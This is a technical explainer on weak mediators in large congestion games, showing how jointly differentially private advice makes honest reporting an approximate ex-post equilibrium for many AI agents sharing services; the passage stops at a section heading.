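# Coordinating Many AI Agents with a Mediator That Can Only Listen and Advise

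## The setting: shared resources, private types and a mediator that only advises

A weak mediator is a service that asks the participants in a shared situation what they want, works out a plan from their answers, and privately sends each one a suggestion. It cannot check the answers, and nobody has to follow the suggestions. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The standard example is road traffic, where a navigation app can recommend a route, but a driver may ignore the advice or lie to the app to get a better road.

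AI agents raise the same problem. An AI agent here means a running AI system that acts for someone, for instance by booking, buying or running computations on services that many other agents use at the same moment. When the agents work for different people, nobody can command them all, and a coordinator may have only voluntary reports and advice to work with. Game theorists have proved that reports and advice can do much to coordinate agents in a family of situations called congestion games, provided there are enough agents.

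### Nine hundred agents and two services

Suppose 900 AI agents, each working for a different user, have one job apiece to run this hour. Two services, A and B, can run these jobs. Both slow down as more agents use them, and B slows down twice as fast. On a scale from 0 to 1, the delay on A is y/1800 when y agents use it, and the delay on B is y/900. Of the 900 agents, 200 can use only A because their users have no account with B, 100 can use only B, and the other 600 can use either.

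If 600 agents end up on A and 300 on B, the delay is one third on both services and no agent gains by switching. An agent that moved from A to B would bring B's load to 301 and face a delay of 0.3344 instead of 0.3333. But this split is hard to reach. If all 600 flexible agents choose A because they think it is the better service, A carries 800 agents at a delay of 0.44, while the 100 agents on B have a delay of only 0.11. If they all foresee the rush and choose B instead, B carries 700 at a delay of 0.78. Even an agent that knew the right split would not know whether to be one of the 400 flexible agents on A or one of the 200 on B.

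The right split also depends on facts that no single agent knows. If 500 agents had been tied to B instead of 100, with 200 tied to A and 200 flexible, every flexible agent should have gone to A.

### Congestion games, types and size

The example is a congestion game. Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Mediators in Large Games*, define one by n agents, a set E of m facilities, and a loss function ℓ for each facility that turns the number of its users into a number between 0 and 1. An action is a set of facilities, and an agent's cost is the sum of the losses on the facilities it picks:

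$$c(\tau_i, a) = \sum_{e \in a_i} \ell_e(y_e(a))$$

Here a is the list of everyone's actions, a_i is agent i's own action, and y_e(a) is the number of agents on facility e. In the example, the facilities are the two services, so m = 2, and each action contains just one of them. In a traffic game, the facilities are road segments and an action is a whole route. An AI agent that needs a search index and then a block of computing time would choose both facilities in one action and incur the delay on each. Since each loss is at most 1, no agent's cost can exceed m, so m can serve as the upper bound U.

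The symbol τ_i stands for the agent's type, which is its private information. In games generally, a type can cover anything that affects how an agent values outcomes. In this congestion model, it only determines which sets of facilities the agent can use. The type is "only A", "only B" or "either" in the example, and a starting point and a destination on the roads. All agents on a facility suffer the same loss, so the model can't represent a user who minds waiting on A but not on B. The model also assumes private values, meaning that an agent's loss depends on its own type and on what everybody does, but not directly on anybody else's type.

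Two numbers measure how much one agent matters to the others. Sensitivity, σ, is the most that one extra user can change the loss on any facility:

$$\sigma = \max_{e,\,y} |\ell_e(y+1) - \ell_e(y)|$$

In the example it is 1/900, which comes from B. Largeness, λ, applies to any game and not only to congestion games. It is the most that one agent's change of action can alter another agent's payoff. For any two different agents i and j, any two actions of agent i, and any actions of the rest,

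$$|u(\tau_j, (a_i, a_{-i})) - u(\tau_j, (a_i', a_{-i}))| \le \lambda$$

where u is utility (in the example, one minus the delay) and the subscript −i means "everyone except i". The name is a little unfortunate, since a game counts as large when λ is small. A congestion game has λ = mσ, because an agent can share at most m facilities with another. For the two services this gives 2/900, a safe overestimate: each agent uses only one service, so the true effect never exceeds 1/900.

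Nothing here limits how much an agent's choice affects the agent itself, and the choice between a crowded service and an empty one can matter a great deal to that agent. Having many agents also isn't enough to make λ small. If A worked well for 499 users and crashed when the 500th arrived, one agent could ruin the hour for all the others, and adding more agents to the game would not change that.

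### Four kinds of equilibrium

An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that no agent can gain by leaving on its own. The versions below differ in what an agent knows when it considers leaving. Each has an approximate form, in which an agent can gain at most a small amount η by leaving.

The simplest setting is complete information, where every type is common knowledge. A list of actions a is an η-approximate Nash equilibrium if no agent can gain more than η by changing its own action while the others keep theirs:

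$$u_i(a) \ge u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - \eta \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and action } a_i'$$

The split of 600 and 300 is a Nash equilibrium with η = 0. This holds whichever 400 flexible agents go to A, so the example has an enormous number of equilibria, and the agents have to coordinate on the same one.

A correlated equilibrium brings in a source of advice. Something draws a whole list of actions a from a probability distribution π and shows each agent only its own part. The distribution is an η-approximate correlated equilibrium if no agent can gain more than η by any rule f for reinterpreting what it sees:

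$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[u_i(a)] \ge \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[u_i(f(a_i), a_{-i})] - \eta \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and rule } f$$

Choosing 400 of the 600 flexible agents by lot and sending them to A would meet the condition. The condition is weaker than Nash equilibrium in one respect that matters for mediators, because it only ensures that an agent has no reason to switch when it sees just its own suggestion. An agent that learned the others' suggestions might well want to switch.

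Both definitions take the types as known. When agents know only their own, the object to study is a strategy s_i, a rule that assigns an action to each type the agent might have. The usual approach gives all agents a common prior P, a shared and correct probability distribution over types. Strategies form an η-approximate Bayes-Nash equilibrium if each agent does nearly as well as it can on average, given its own type:

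$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau_{-i} \sim P(\cdot \mid \tau_i)}[u(\tau_i, s(\tau))] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\tau_{-i} \sim P(\cdot \mid \tau_i)}[u(\tau_i, (a_i', s_{-i}(\tau_{-i})))] - \eta$$

Suppose the agents all correctly believe that any given agent is tied to A with probability 2/9, tied to B with probability 1/9, and otherwise flexible. If each flexible agent goes to A with probability 2/3 and to B otherwise, the expected loads are about 600 and 300, and no agent can gain noticeably by choosing differently. But this depends entirely on the prior being correct. If 500 agents are in fact tied to B and only 200 are flexible, the same rule sends about 67 of the flexible agents to B, where the delay is 0.63, when they could have had a delay of about 0.19 at A.

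An ex-post equilibrium removes the prior. The strategies must remain nearly best whatever types the other agents turn out to have:

$$u(\tau_i, s(\tau)) \ge u(\tau_i, (a_i', s_{-i}(\tau_{-i}))) - \eta \quad \text{for every type profile } \tau$$

Strategies that pass this test also form a Bayes-Nash equilibrium under every possible prior at once. Kearns and colleagues call this a very strong requirement that one should not expect arbitrary games to meet, and the example of the two services shows why. A flexible agent should choose A if all the other agents are tied to B, and B if they are all tied to A. It cannot tell these cases apart without outside information, so no fixed rule is close to right in both.

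### Adding the mediator

A mediator supplies the missing information. It is an algorithm M that knows how each service slows down, takes one report per agent, and suggests one action to each agent that took part. Rogers and Roth (2014) describe the limits of a weak mediator in *Asymptotically Truthful Equilibrium Selection in Large Congestion Games*. It cannot force agents to use it or follow its suggestions, and agents that use it may lie in their reports.

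Adding the mediator turns the original game into a new one in which an agent picks a report and a way of using the answer. Its options are

$$\{(\tau_i', f_i) : f_i \text{ turns suggestions for type } \tau_i' \text{ into actions open to } i\} \;\cup\; \{(\bot, f_i) : f_i \text{ constant}\}$$

The first set covers agents that opt in. Such an agent reports some type τ′, true or not, receives a suggestion, and applies any function f it likes to the suggestion before acting. The symbol ⊥ in the second set means "no report". An agent that opts out receives nothing, so its f can only be a constant: it picks an action and plays it. The mediator may use randomness, so an agent's payoff in the new game is its expected payoff in the old one, computed with its true type:

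$$u_M(\tau_i, (\tau', f)) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim M(\tau')}[u(\tau_i, f(a))]$$

This leaves agents a lot of freedom. A flexible agent could claim to be tied to A, hoping the mediator will steer others away from it. It could claim to be tied to B, so that the mediator counts it there, and then go to A. It could also report honestly and always do the opposite of what the mediator suggests. An agent that can use only A might claim to be flexible, in which case its f must map a suggestion of B to A.

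Good behaviour is the choice to opt in, report the true type and follow the suggestion, so f leaves the suggestion unchanged. An agent that behaves well still knows only its own type, but the service it ends up on depends on the reports of all 900 agents. This is how a simple rule for one agent can work whatever the others' types are.

The strong mediator differs only in that it gets the true type of any agent that opts in. Agents may still stay out or ignore the advice. One can think of this as a power to verify, which for the two services would mean being able to look up which accounts each user holds.

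### Weaker and stronger relatives

The earliest related model is the communication device of Forges (1986), in *An Approach to Communication Equilibrium*. In its basic form, players report their types to the device and receive recommended actions. In equilibrium they are "sincere and obedient", as *Sequential Equilibria in Games with Communication* puts it. The device cannot verify types, so it is weak in that respect too, but the equilibrium is Bayes-Nash and depends on a prior. Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanism Design in Large Games*, point out two further differences. Forges asked which payoffs such devices can achieve, not how to build one, and the players in Forges's model cannot opt out. For AI agents on the open internet, the prior is probably the harder requirement to meet, because the designer would need a reliable distribution over the instructions of users they have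 never met.

Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied mediators with other powers. In *K-Implementation* (2011), which later papers cite by its 2003 version, an outside party can promise payments but cannot change the rules or force anyone to do anything. The opening example is a small version of the one above. Two agents each choose between a fast service, worth 6 to a lone user, and a slow one, worth 4. If both choose the same service, it is worth half as much to each. The outside party promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast service, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. The fast service is then best for agent 1 whatever agent 2 does, and the slow service is best for agent 2 whatever agent 1 does. Agent 1 therefore chooses the fast service and agent 2 the slow one, so the outside party pays nothing.

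More generally, in a finite game where each player has at least two strategies, the least the party must actually pay to bring about an outcome is the sum of what each player could gain by deviating from it alone. The outcomes it can bring about for free are therefore exactly the Nash equilibria. To do this, the party must be credible, see what everyone did and, in the basic version, know everyone's payoffs.

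In *Strong mediated equilibrium*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009) study a mediator that asks agents for the right to act in their place and makes no payments. Agents that refuse play for themselves. Such delegation can make an outcome stable against groups of agents that deviate together, which advice alone generally cannot do. The paper assumes public payoffs. A design by Itai Ashlagi and co-authors (2009) drops this assumption and lets agents misreport. But agents must still hand over control, as Cummings, Kearns and colleagues (2014) note in *Privacy and Truthful Equilibrium Selection for Aggregative Games*.

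| Mediator | Verifies types | Enforces actions | Pays | Needs a prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak mediator | No | No | No | No |
| Strong mediator | Yes, if the agent opts in | No | No | No |
| Forges's communication device (1986) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Monderer and Tennenholtz, payments (2003) | No; payoffs public in the basic version | No | Yes | No |
| Monderer and Tennenholtz, delegation (2009) | No; payoffs public | Yes, if the agent opts in | No | No |

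### How the construction developed

Kearns and colleagues posted the first paper in this line of work in 2012. In its August 2013 version, *Mechanism Design in Large Games*, they called the device a "recommender mechanism" or proxy. It was a strong mediator in the sense used here, because agents could stay out or ignore it but could not lie to it. It worked for any large game, and when agents opted in and obeyed, their play formed an approximate correlated equilibrium. In 2013 Rogers and Roth allowed agents to lie in large congestion games and reached a Nash equilibrium instead of a correlated one. In their abstract, they call the earlier device a "weak mediator" but also write that agents who opted in "did not have the power to lie about their type", so "weak" does not always have its present meaning in the older papers. Both papers appeared at conferences in 2014, the first at ITCS and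 the second at EC. *Robust Mediators in Large Games*, which all five authors wrote together in 2015, subsumes both and defines "weak" and "strong" as used here. By then Cummings and colleagues had extended the weak mediator beyond congestion games to games in which each agent's payoff depends on its own action and a few totals over everyone's actions.

### The result

For congestion games whose largeness λ shrinks in proportion to 1/n, Kearns and colleagues construct a weak mediator under which good behaviour is an η′-approximate ex-post equilibrium, with

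$$\eta' = \tilde{O}\left(\left(\frac{m^3 (\log n)^2}{n}\right)^{1/4}\right)$$

The symbol Õ hides constants and further logarithmic factors. If all the others behave well, an agent can expect to gain at most η′ by staying out, lying, disobeying, or both lying and disobeying, whatever the others' types are. When everyone behaves well, their actions form an η′-approximate Nash equilibrium of the game in which their true types are public. The mediator achieves this by computing its suggestions under joint differential privacy, which guarantees that one agent's report barely changes the distribution of suggestions sent to all the others.

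The bound goes to zero as the number of agents grows, but slowly. With the number of facilities fixed and logarithms ignored, halving it takes sixteen times as many agents. The bound also covers only what one agent can gain by deviating alone, and it assumes that the agent's cost function has a form the mediator already knows. Both restrictions are fairly natural for drivers with routing apps, whom Kearns and colleagues had in mind, but less natural for AI agents. A user's instructions may not correspond to any type on the mediator's list, one firm may run thousands of agents and care only about their combined result, and agents with different owners may run on the same model and so depart from the advice in the same way at the same time. It is an open question whether a mediator that can only listen and advise can coordinate such agents, and how many of them it would need.

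## Why agents might lie, and the condition that removes the gain

A straightforward mediator takes the agents' reports at face value, computes a Nash equilibrium of the game they describe, and advises each agent to play its part. If every report is honest, no agent can gain by disobeying while the others follow their advice, by the definition of a Nash equilibrium. But a lie changes the input to the calculation, so the mediator may advise all the other agents to act differently. The definition doesn't cover this case, so an agent may still gain by lying, however many agents there are.

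In the example of the 900 agents and two services, a flexible agent gains nothing by lying. Every Nash equilibrium puts 600 agents on A and 300 on B, so the others split in almost the same way whatever the agent reports. An agent may gain by lying, however, in games with several equilibria that suit different agents.

### One lie that moves everyone

Suppose n agents each choose between two facilities, A and B, such as two data formats, and each agent does better the more others choose the same one. An agent's loss from using a facility is 1 − y/n when y agents use it. An agent's type is the facility it dislikes, and using that facility adds 0.2 to its loss. This is still a congestion game because the extra loss can be modeled as a third facility with a constant loss of 0.2, which an agent must include in its action whenever it picks the facility it dislikes. The game is also large, since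 one more user changes the loss from A or B by only 1/n.

If everyone is on A, the shared cost is zero and the agents that dislike A each have a cost of 0.2. An agent that moved to B would be alone there and have a cost of at least 1 − 1/n, so it stays. Everyone being on A is therefore an exact Nash equilibrium whatever the agents' types are, and so is everyone being on B.

The mediator has to send everyone to A or everyone to B. Suppose it counts the agents that report disliking B, and chooses A if the count is even and B if it is odd. With 900 agents, of whom 501 dislike B, everyone goes to B and those 501 agents lose 0.2 each. If one of them claims to dislike A instead, the count drops to 500, the mediator sends everyone to A, and the liar loses nothing. The agent gains 0.2 by lying, and would gain as much among nine million agents. It could also gain 0.2 by not using the mediator, because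 the count would again drop to 500, the other 899 agents would go to A, and it could join them there.

Largeness doesn't prevent this because it only limits how much an agent can affect others by changing its own action. The liar changed 899 other agents' actions at once. Each change affects the liar's cost by only 1/900, but together they lower its cost of using A from almost 1 to 0.

Pai and Roth (2013), in *Privacy and Mechanism Design*, give a similar example. A large number of people choose between the beach and the mountains, and everyone likes company. If a fraction p of them go to the beach, a beach lover gets 10p there and 5(1 − p) in the mountains, while a mountain lover gets 5p at the beach and 10(1 − p) in the mountains. The mediator sends everyone to the place that the minority prefers. When mountain lovers have a bare majority, everyone goes to the beach and each mountain lover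 gets 5. If one of them claims to be a beach lover, mountain lovers appear to be the minority, so the mediator sends everyone to the mountains and the liar gets 10.

Both rules are perverse, and a sensible one would remove the gain from lying in these two games. If the mediator sent everyone to the place that most agents prefer, a lie could only push the outcome the wrong way for the liar. But in a network with many facilities, the mediator has to choose among a vast number of equilibria without a simple vote to decide, and an algorithm that finds one of them may not be stable. Kearns and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that finding an exact correlated equilibrium subject to some objective is a linear programming problem, and that small changes to such a problem can change its solution drastically.

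### Differential privacy, ordinary and joint

The mediator therefore needs a way to compute an equilibrium so that one agent's report hardly affects what it tells the others. This relies on the older principle that participants with no influence on the outcome might as well be truthful. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz, 2010) lists economic studies of auctions and exchange markets that rest on this principle.

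The tool that makes it precise came from research on privacy. Cynthia Dwork and three co-authors introduced differential privacy in 2006 to measure the harm that people risk by letting a computation use their data. An algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every agent i, any two reports τ_i and τ_i′ it might make, any reports τ_{−i} by the others, and any set S of possible outputs,

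$$\Pr[M(\tau_i, \tau_{-i}) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(\tau_i', \tau_{-i}) \in S] + \delta$$

The number ε limits the factor by which one agent's report can change the probability of any outcome. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, changing one report can make an outcome at most about 10.5% more likely. δ is a small extra allowance for rare events. The condition must hold whatever the other agents report, so it requires no prior over their types. An algorithm that uses the reports must randomize to meet it.

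Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar noticed in 2007 that such an algorithm also removes most of the gain from lying. Pai and Roth show in a short calculation that an agent can gain at most 2ε by misreporting if ε ≤ 1, δ = 0, and utilities are between 0 and 1 and depend only on the algorithm's output.

A mediator can't be differentially private in this sense, because its output is the whole list of suggestions, including the one for the agent whose report is in question. In the two-service example, let S be the event that the mediator suggests A to agent i. This event must have probability 1 if the agent reports that it can use only A, and probability 0 if it reports that it can use only B. The definition then requires 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ, so δ must be at least 1, and every mechanism satisfies the condition when δ = 1. Rogers and Roth call the task "plainly not possible" for this reason. Roth (2014),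 in *Private Equilibrium Computation Yields Truthful Mediators (Part 1)*, argues more generally that if a suggestion barely depends on an agent's type, it can be a best response only if the agent's costs barely depend on its type either, which is true in few games of interest.

Kearns and colleagues solved the problem by leaving the agent's own suggestion out of the condition. M is (ε, δ)-jointly differentially private if, for the same agents and reports and for any set S of possible suggestions to the other n − 1 agents,

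$$\Pr[M(\tau_i, \tau_{-i})_{-i} \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(\tau_i', \tau_{-i})_{-i} \in S] + \delta$$

The only change is the subscript −i after M, which removes agent i's suggestion from the list. That suggestion may now depend on agent i's report in any way, but the other agents' suggestions may depend on that report only slightly.

The word "joint" means that the condition covers the other agents' suggestions as a group. Suppose a mediator tosses one coin for all the others if agent i reports one type, and a separate coin for each of them if it reports the other type. Each of the other agents goes to A with probability ½ either way. But in the game where company is good, agent i cares a lot about the difference, because one coin puts all the others in the same place and separate coins split them about evenly. The definition rules out this mediator and also the parity mediator, where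 one report changes the probability that all the others go to A from 0 to 1.

Joint differential privacy also gives agents some privacy. Even if all the other agents pool their suggestions, they learn very little about the remaining agent's type. Kearns and colleagues note that agents therefore have almost no reason to avoid participating, even if they consider their types sensitive, as an AI agent might if its type reflects a user's confidential instructions. However, the mediator still reads every report, and the protection no longer holds if an agent makes its own suggestion public.

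### The theorem

Joint differential privacy alone doesn't make honesty pay. Suppose that, in the example of the two services, the mediator sends every agent that reports being flexible to B. No agent's report affects anybody else's suggestion, so the privacy is perfect. But the delay on B is then 0.78, and a flexible agent that claims to be tied to A gets a delay of 0.11. The parity mediator has the opposite defect, since its suggestions form an exact equilibrium but one report can change them all. Kearns and colleagues show that a mediator with both properties works:

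**Theorem.** Let M be (ε, δ)-jointly differentially private, and suppose that for any list of reported types it computes, with probability at least 1 − β, an η-approximate Nash equilibrium of the game those types define. Then good behaviour is an η′-approximate ex-post equilibrium of the game with the mediator, where

$$\eta' = \eta + U(\varepsilon + \beta + \delta)$$

and all utilities lie between 0 and U.

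For example, if U = 1, η = 0.02, ε = 0.05 and β = δ = 0.001, then η′ = 0.072. An agent that deviates alone can then expect to gain at most 7.2% of the distance between the worst and best possible outcomes.

The proof is short. Fix the true types τ and an agent i, and let all the others behave well. Agent i considers reporting something else and applying a function f′ to the suggestion it gets back. Write τ′ for the list of reports in that case, which differs from τ only in agent i's entry. Next, define g as the best payoff agent i could possibly get if it knew exactly what all the others were doing:

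$$g(a_{-i}) = \max_{b \in A_i} u(\tau_i, (b, a_{-i}))$$

where A_i is the set of actions open to agent i. The argument compares honesty with g, and then g with the deviation.

**Step 1: honesty nearly achieves g.** When the mediator succeeds in computing an η-approximate Nash equilibrium, agent i's suggestion is within η of its best reply to the others' actions, so its payoff is at least g − η. When the mediator fails, which happens with probability at most β, the payoff can fall short of g by as much as U. On average,

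$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim M(\tau)}[u(\tau_i, a)] \ge \mathbb{E}_{a \sim M(\tau)}[g(a_{-i})] - \eta - U\beta$$

**Step 2: a lie barely changes g.** The value of g depends only on what the others do, and joint differential privacy limits how much agent i's report can affect that. The definition deals in probabilities of events and the proof needs an average, but g lies between 0 and U, so its average is the integral of Pr[g > z] as z runs from 0 to U. Applying the definition at every z and integrating gives

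$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim M(\tau')}[g(a_{-i})] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim M(\tau)}[g(a_{-i})] + U\delta$$

which rearranges to

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim M(\tau)}[g(a_{-i})] \ge e^{-\varepsilon}\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim M(\tau')}[g(a_{-i})] - U\delta$$

**Step 3: turn the factor into a subtraction.** Since e^{−ε} ≥ 1 − ε and the average of g is at most U, multiplying it by e^{−ε} removes at most Uε:

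$$e^{-\varepsilon}\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim M(\tau')}[g(a_{-i})] \ge \mathbb{E}_{a \sim M(\tau')}[g(a_{-i})] - U\varepsilon$$

**Step 4: no deviation beats g.** Whatever f′ does with the suggestion, it ends in some action open to agent i, and g is the payoff from the best such action:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim M(\tau')}[g(a_{-i})] \ge \mathbb{E}_{a \sim M(\tau')}[u(\tau_i, (f'(a_i), a_{-i}))]$$

The right-hand side is what agent i gets by deviating. Together, the four steps show that agent i gets at most η + U(ε + β + δ) less by being honest and obedient, which is the bound in the theorem. The argument doesn't depend on which types the agents have, so the bound holds for every list of types and the equilibrium is ex-post.

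### What the proof allows a deviator to know

An agent could lie to get a more informative suggestion. Joint differential privacy doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't limit how an agent's suggestion depends on its own report or what that suggestion reveals about the others. Step 4 shows that this does no harm, because g is the payoff of an imaginary agent that sees all the others' actions before it chooses, while a real deviator sees only its own suggestion. Even if a lie produced a suggestion that listed all the other 899 agents' choices, the bound would stay the same.

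This works because the mediator computes a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, which is a definite list of actions rather than a probability distribution over them. The mediator may use randomness to find the list, but once the list is fixed, no agent could gain more than η by switching actions, even if it saw the whole list. Information about the other agents is therefore almost useless to an honest agent and gives a liar almost no advantage.

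The proof also uses the equilibrium property only for the true reports. If an agent lies, the mediator may well compute an equilibrium of the wrong game, but this is harmless as long as its suggestions to the other agents stay nearly the same as if the agent had told the truth.

Steps 2 and 3 also cover opting out, because the definition of joint differential privacy includes ⊥, the symbol for "no report", among the reports an agent can switch to. An agent that opts out plays a fixed action, which is a special case of f′ in Step 4.

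The proof also does not rely on congestion, so the theorem applies to any game for which someone can find a mediator with the two properties. Cummings and colleagues use it in their extension beyond congestion games. More recently, *Ensuring Truthfulness in Distributed Aggregative Optimization* (2025) uses joint differential privacy to limit the gain from lying when no central service collects the reports.

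The formula differs slightly between papers. Rogers and Roth's 2013 version is η + 2Lε + Lβ + δ, where L is the largest number of facilities in any action and therefore a bound on cost. The 2 appears because they work with costs and use the inequality e^ε ≤ 1 + 2ε. Their δ term is missing the factor L that follows from the integral in Step 2, and the 2015 version includes it.

### A repaired mediator

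The game in which company is good shows how the theorem works in practice. Pai and Roth describe a standard tool called the exponential mechanism, which gives each option a score and picks it with a probability that grows exponentially with the score. Let the score of A be k_A, the number of agents that report preferring it, and define k_B in the same way. The mediator then sends everyone to A with probability

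$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\varepsilon (k_A - k_B)/2}}$$

and to B otherwise. With ε = 0.1 and 500 agents who prefer A against 400 who prefer B, everyone goes to A with probability 0.9933. If one of the 500 lies, the probability becomes 0.9926. Under the parity rule the same lie could have moved it from 0 to 1.

Both outcomes are exact equilibria and the mechanism has δ = 0, so η and β are also zero and the theorem gives η′ = Uε. Costs in this game never exceed 1.2, so η′ is 0.12. The actual gain from lying is negative, because a lie always moves the probability in the direction the liar doesn't want. The theorem's bound has to cover every game and every mediator with the two properties, so it can be very loose in a particular case.

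In most congestion games, the mediator has to find an equilibrium rather than hold a vote between two known ones, and it has to do so using noisy information about the agents' reports. A smaller ε requires more noise, which usually makes η larger, so the mediator can't make both as small as it likes. The algorithm of Kearns and colleagues, which simulates the agents' moves using deliberately noisy counts of the users on each facility, has to balance the two.

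### Why a correlated equilibrium will not do

Roth (2014), in *Private Equilibrium Computation Yields Truthful Mediators (Part 3)*, notes that efficient algorithms can approximate a correlated equilibrium as closely as desired in any game, whereas there is likely no efficient algorithm that finds Nash equilibria in general. But if the mediator computes a jointly private correlated equilibrium instead, honest reports are not always nearly optimal. The 2015 paper, which Pai and Roth co-wrote, contains a counterexample, although their 2013 survey had treated such an equilibrium as enough.

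Player 1 and player 2 each go to the beach or the mountain. Player 1 gets the same payoff whatever happens. Player 2 gets ½ for choosing the beach. It also gets 1 for being where player 1 is if it is social, or for being where player 1 is not if it is antisocial. The mediator tosses a fair coin to decide where to send player 1. It suggests the beach to player 2 if player 2 reports that it is social, and the place player 1 is not going to if player 2 reports that it is antisocial.

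These suggestions form an exact correlated equilibrium for either report. A social player 2 that hears "beach" has learned nothing about player 1, and the beach is its better guess. An antisocial player 2 is sent away from player 1, as it prefers. The mediator also has perfect joint differential privacy, because the suggestion to player 1 doesn't depend on player 2's report.

Yet a social player 2 should lie. If it claims to be antisocial, its suggestion gives away where player 1 is going, and it can then do the opposite of what the mediator suggests:

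| Player 1 goes to | Payoff if player 2 is honest and obeys | Payoff if player 2 lies and does the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Beach | 3/2 | 3/2 |
| Mountain | 1/2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 5/4 |

A social player 2 gains from the lie only if it also disobeys the mediator's advice. If it reported honestly and then went to the mountain, it would average ½, and if it lied and then obeyed, it would average ¼. The definition of correlated equilibrium rules out gains from disobeying after an honest report, and joint privacy rules out gains from influencing the other players, but neither rules out gains from a lie told only to get information.

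Step 1 of the proof fails here. An agent that saw player 1's action could always match it and average 5/4, while an honest agent earns 1, so the suggestion falls short of g by ¼ on average. If the suggestions were a Nash equilibrium, a social player 2 would have had nothing to learn.

Adding more players doesn't by itself remove the gain from lying. Kearns and colleagues suggest replacing player 1 with a large odd number of such players and letting player 2 match or avoid the majority. A single player can change the majority, so this game isn't strictly large, but a small change makes it so. Suppose player 2's extra payoff is the fraction of the others who are in the same place as it (or in the other place, if it is antisocial), and the mediator sends all the others to one place with a single coin toss. Each of the N others then affects player 2's payoff by only 1/N, but the payoffs are still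 1 for honesty and 5/4 for the lie.

The counterexample depends on player 2's ability to misreport. If the mediator can verify types, a social player 2 that opts in can only be advised to go to the beach, and one that opts out gets no advice and still does best by going to the beach. For a strong mediator, Kearns and colleagues prove the same bound, η + U(ε + β + δ), with a correlated equilibrium in place of a Nash equilibrium. An agent that opts in and disobeys gains at most η by the definition of correlated equilibrium. One that opts out must choose a fixed action without seeing a suggestion, and privacy keeps its absence from changing the others' actions much. A mediator that can't verify types has to compute a Nash equilibrium.

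### Why the equilibrium is only approximate

The theorem leaves honest agents with a possible gain of η′ from lying. A cleverer mediator can't, in general, reduce this gain to zero, as Kearns and colleagues show with another example about a trip to the beach or the mountain.

Player 1 prefers one of the two places, and its private type is the place it prefers. It gets 1 for going to that place and 0 for going to the other, minus a small amount κ if player 2 goes to the same place as player 1. Player 2 has no private type and no preference between the places, but gets κ for being where player 1 is. If κ is small, say 0.01, neither player can affect the other by more than 0.01, so the game counts as large even with two players.

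If player 1's type is known, the only exact equilibrium is for player 1 to go to the place it prefers and for player 2 to follow. A mediator that computes exact equilibria must therefore always send player 2 to the place player 1 says it prefers. Player 1 can then raise its payoff from 0.99 to 1 by lying about its preference, which sends player 2 to the other place, and going to its preferred place alone.

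Suppose the mediator sends player 2 to a random place whatever player 1 reports. Player 1 then has no reason to lie. But half the time player 2 ends up in the wrong place and could gain κ by moving, so the outcome is only a κ-approximate equilibrium. The mediator can remove either player 1's gain from lying or player 2's gain from moving, but not both.

Verifying types doesn't solve this problem. Kearns and colleagues mention a variant with a single player 2 and an even number of players like player 1, half of each type. One of these players can send player 2 to the other place by withholding its report, because the other type then has a majority of the reports.

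The example isn't a congestion game, because player 2 likes the company that player 1 dislikes. It shows that no mediator can be exact in all large games, but one can be exact in some. In the game with two data formats, a mediator that ignored the reports and always sent everyone to A would produce an exact equilibrium and give no agent a reason to lie. But every agent that dislikes A would incur a penalty of 0.2, even if nearly all agents disliked it.

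### What "honest" means here

The theorem limits how much an agent can gain by lying, but it doesn't prove that the agent will tell the truth or that it tends to be honest.

A well-known objection to using differential privacy in this way, noted in *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* (2011), is that if an algorithm makes the gain from lying tiny, it makes the gain from telling the truth equally tiny. Nissim and colleagues had made the same complaint about McSherry and Talwar's mechanisms, where every report is approximately as good as every other and truth may have no special advantage. They added that some lie may be slightly better than the truth in all circumstances, and that such lies can lead to worse results for whoever runs the mechanism.

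The objection has less force against joint differential privacy, because an agent's own suggestion can depend strongly on its report. Suppose 500 of the 900 agents are tied to B. The right advice for a flexible agent is then A, where the delay will be 0.22. If the agent claims to be tied to B, the mediator can only suggest B, and if the agent follows that advice, its delay is 0.56. An honest report therefore benefits an agent that needs the advice, but a flexible agent that already knew A was the better choice could report anything and still go there.

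Nissim and colleagues found a way to make telling the truth strictly better than lying, but a weak mediator can't use it. In one example, a government can fund two of three retraining programmes and asks people to rank them. Always choosing the pair with the highest total score would tempt people to mark down their second choice so that their first gets in, so the government draws a pair at random, with better odds for pairs that score higher. With a small probability, it instead ignores the scores, draws any pair, and assigns each person to whichever of the two they ranked higher. A false ranking can then put someone in the programme they like less, and this risk outweighs the even smaller gain from influencing the choice. The method works only if the government can hold people to their rankings, whereas an agent that lies to a weak mediator can ignore the suggestion that its lie produces.

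For AI agents, the result therefore depends on how an agent responds to very small gains. An agent that ignores gains below η′ has no reason to lie. An agent that pursues every gain may still lie if it can find a profitable lie, though finding one will often require knowing the other agents' reports. The bound also assumes that all the other agents are honest, and the effects of many small lies told at once can add up. An agent's record of honesty with this kind of mediator is weak evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. The same agent might lie to the parity mediator at the first opportunity, because a lie there gains it 0.2.

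## How the mediator computes its suggestions

Honesty is nearly optimal when the mediator computes an approximate Nash equilibrium and one agent's report barely affects the mediator's suggestions to the others. For congestion games, Kearns and colleagues achieve both with P-BR ("private best responses"), which refines a 2013 algorithm by Rogers and Roth. The mediator collects the reports once, then simulates the agents taking turns to change their actions until hardly any of them could gain much by changing again. It then suggests to each agent the last action that agent took in the simulation.

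### Moving in turn until nobody saves much

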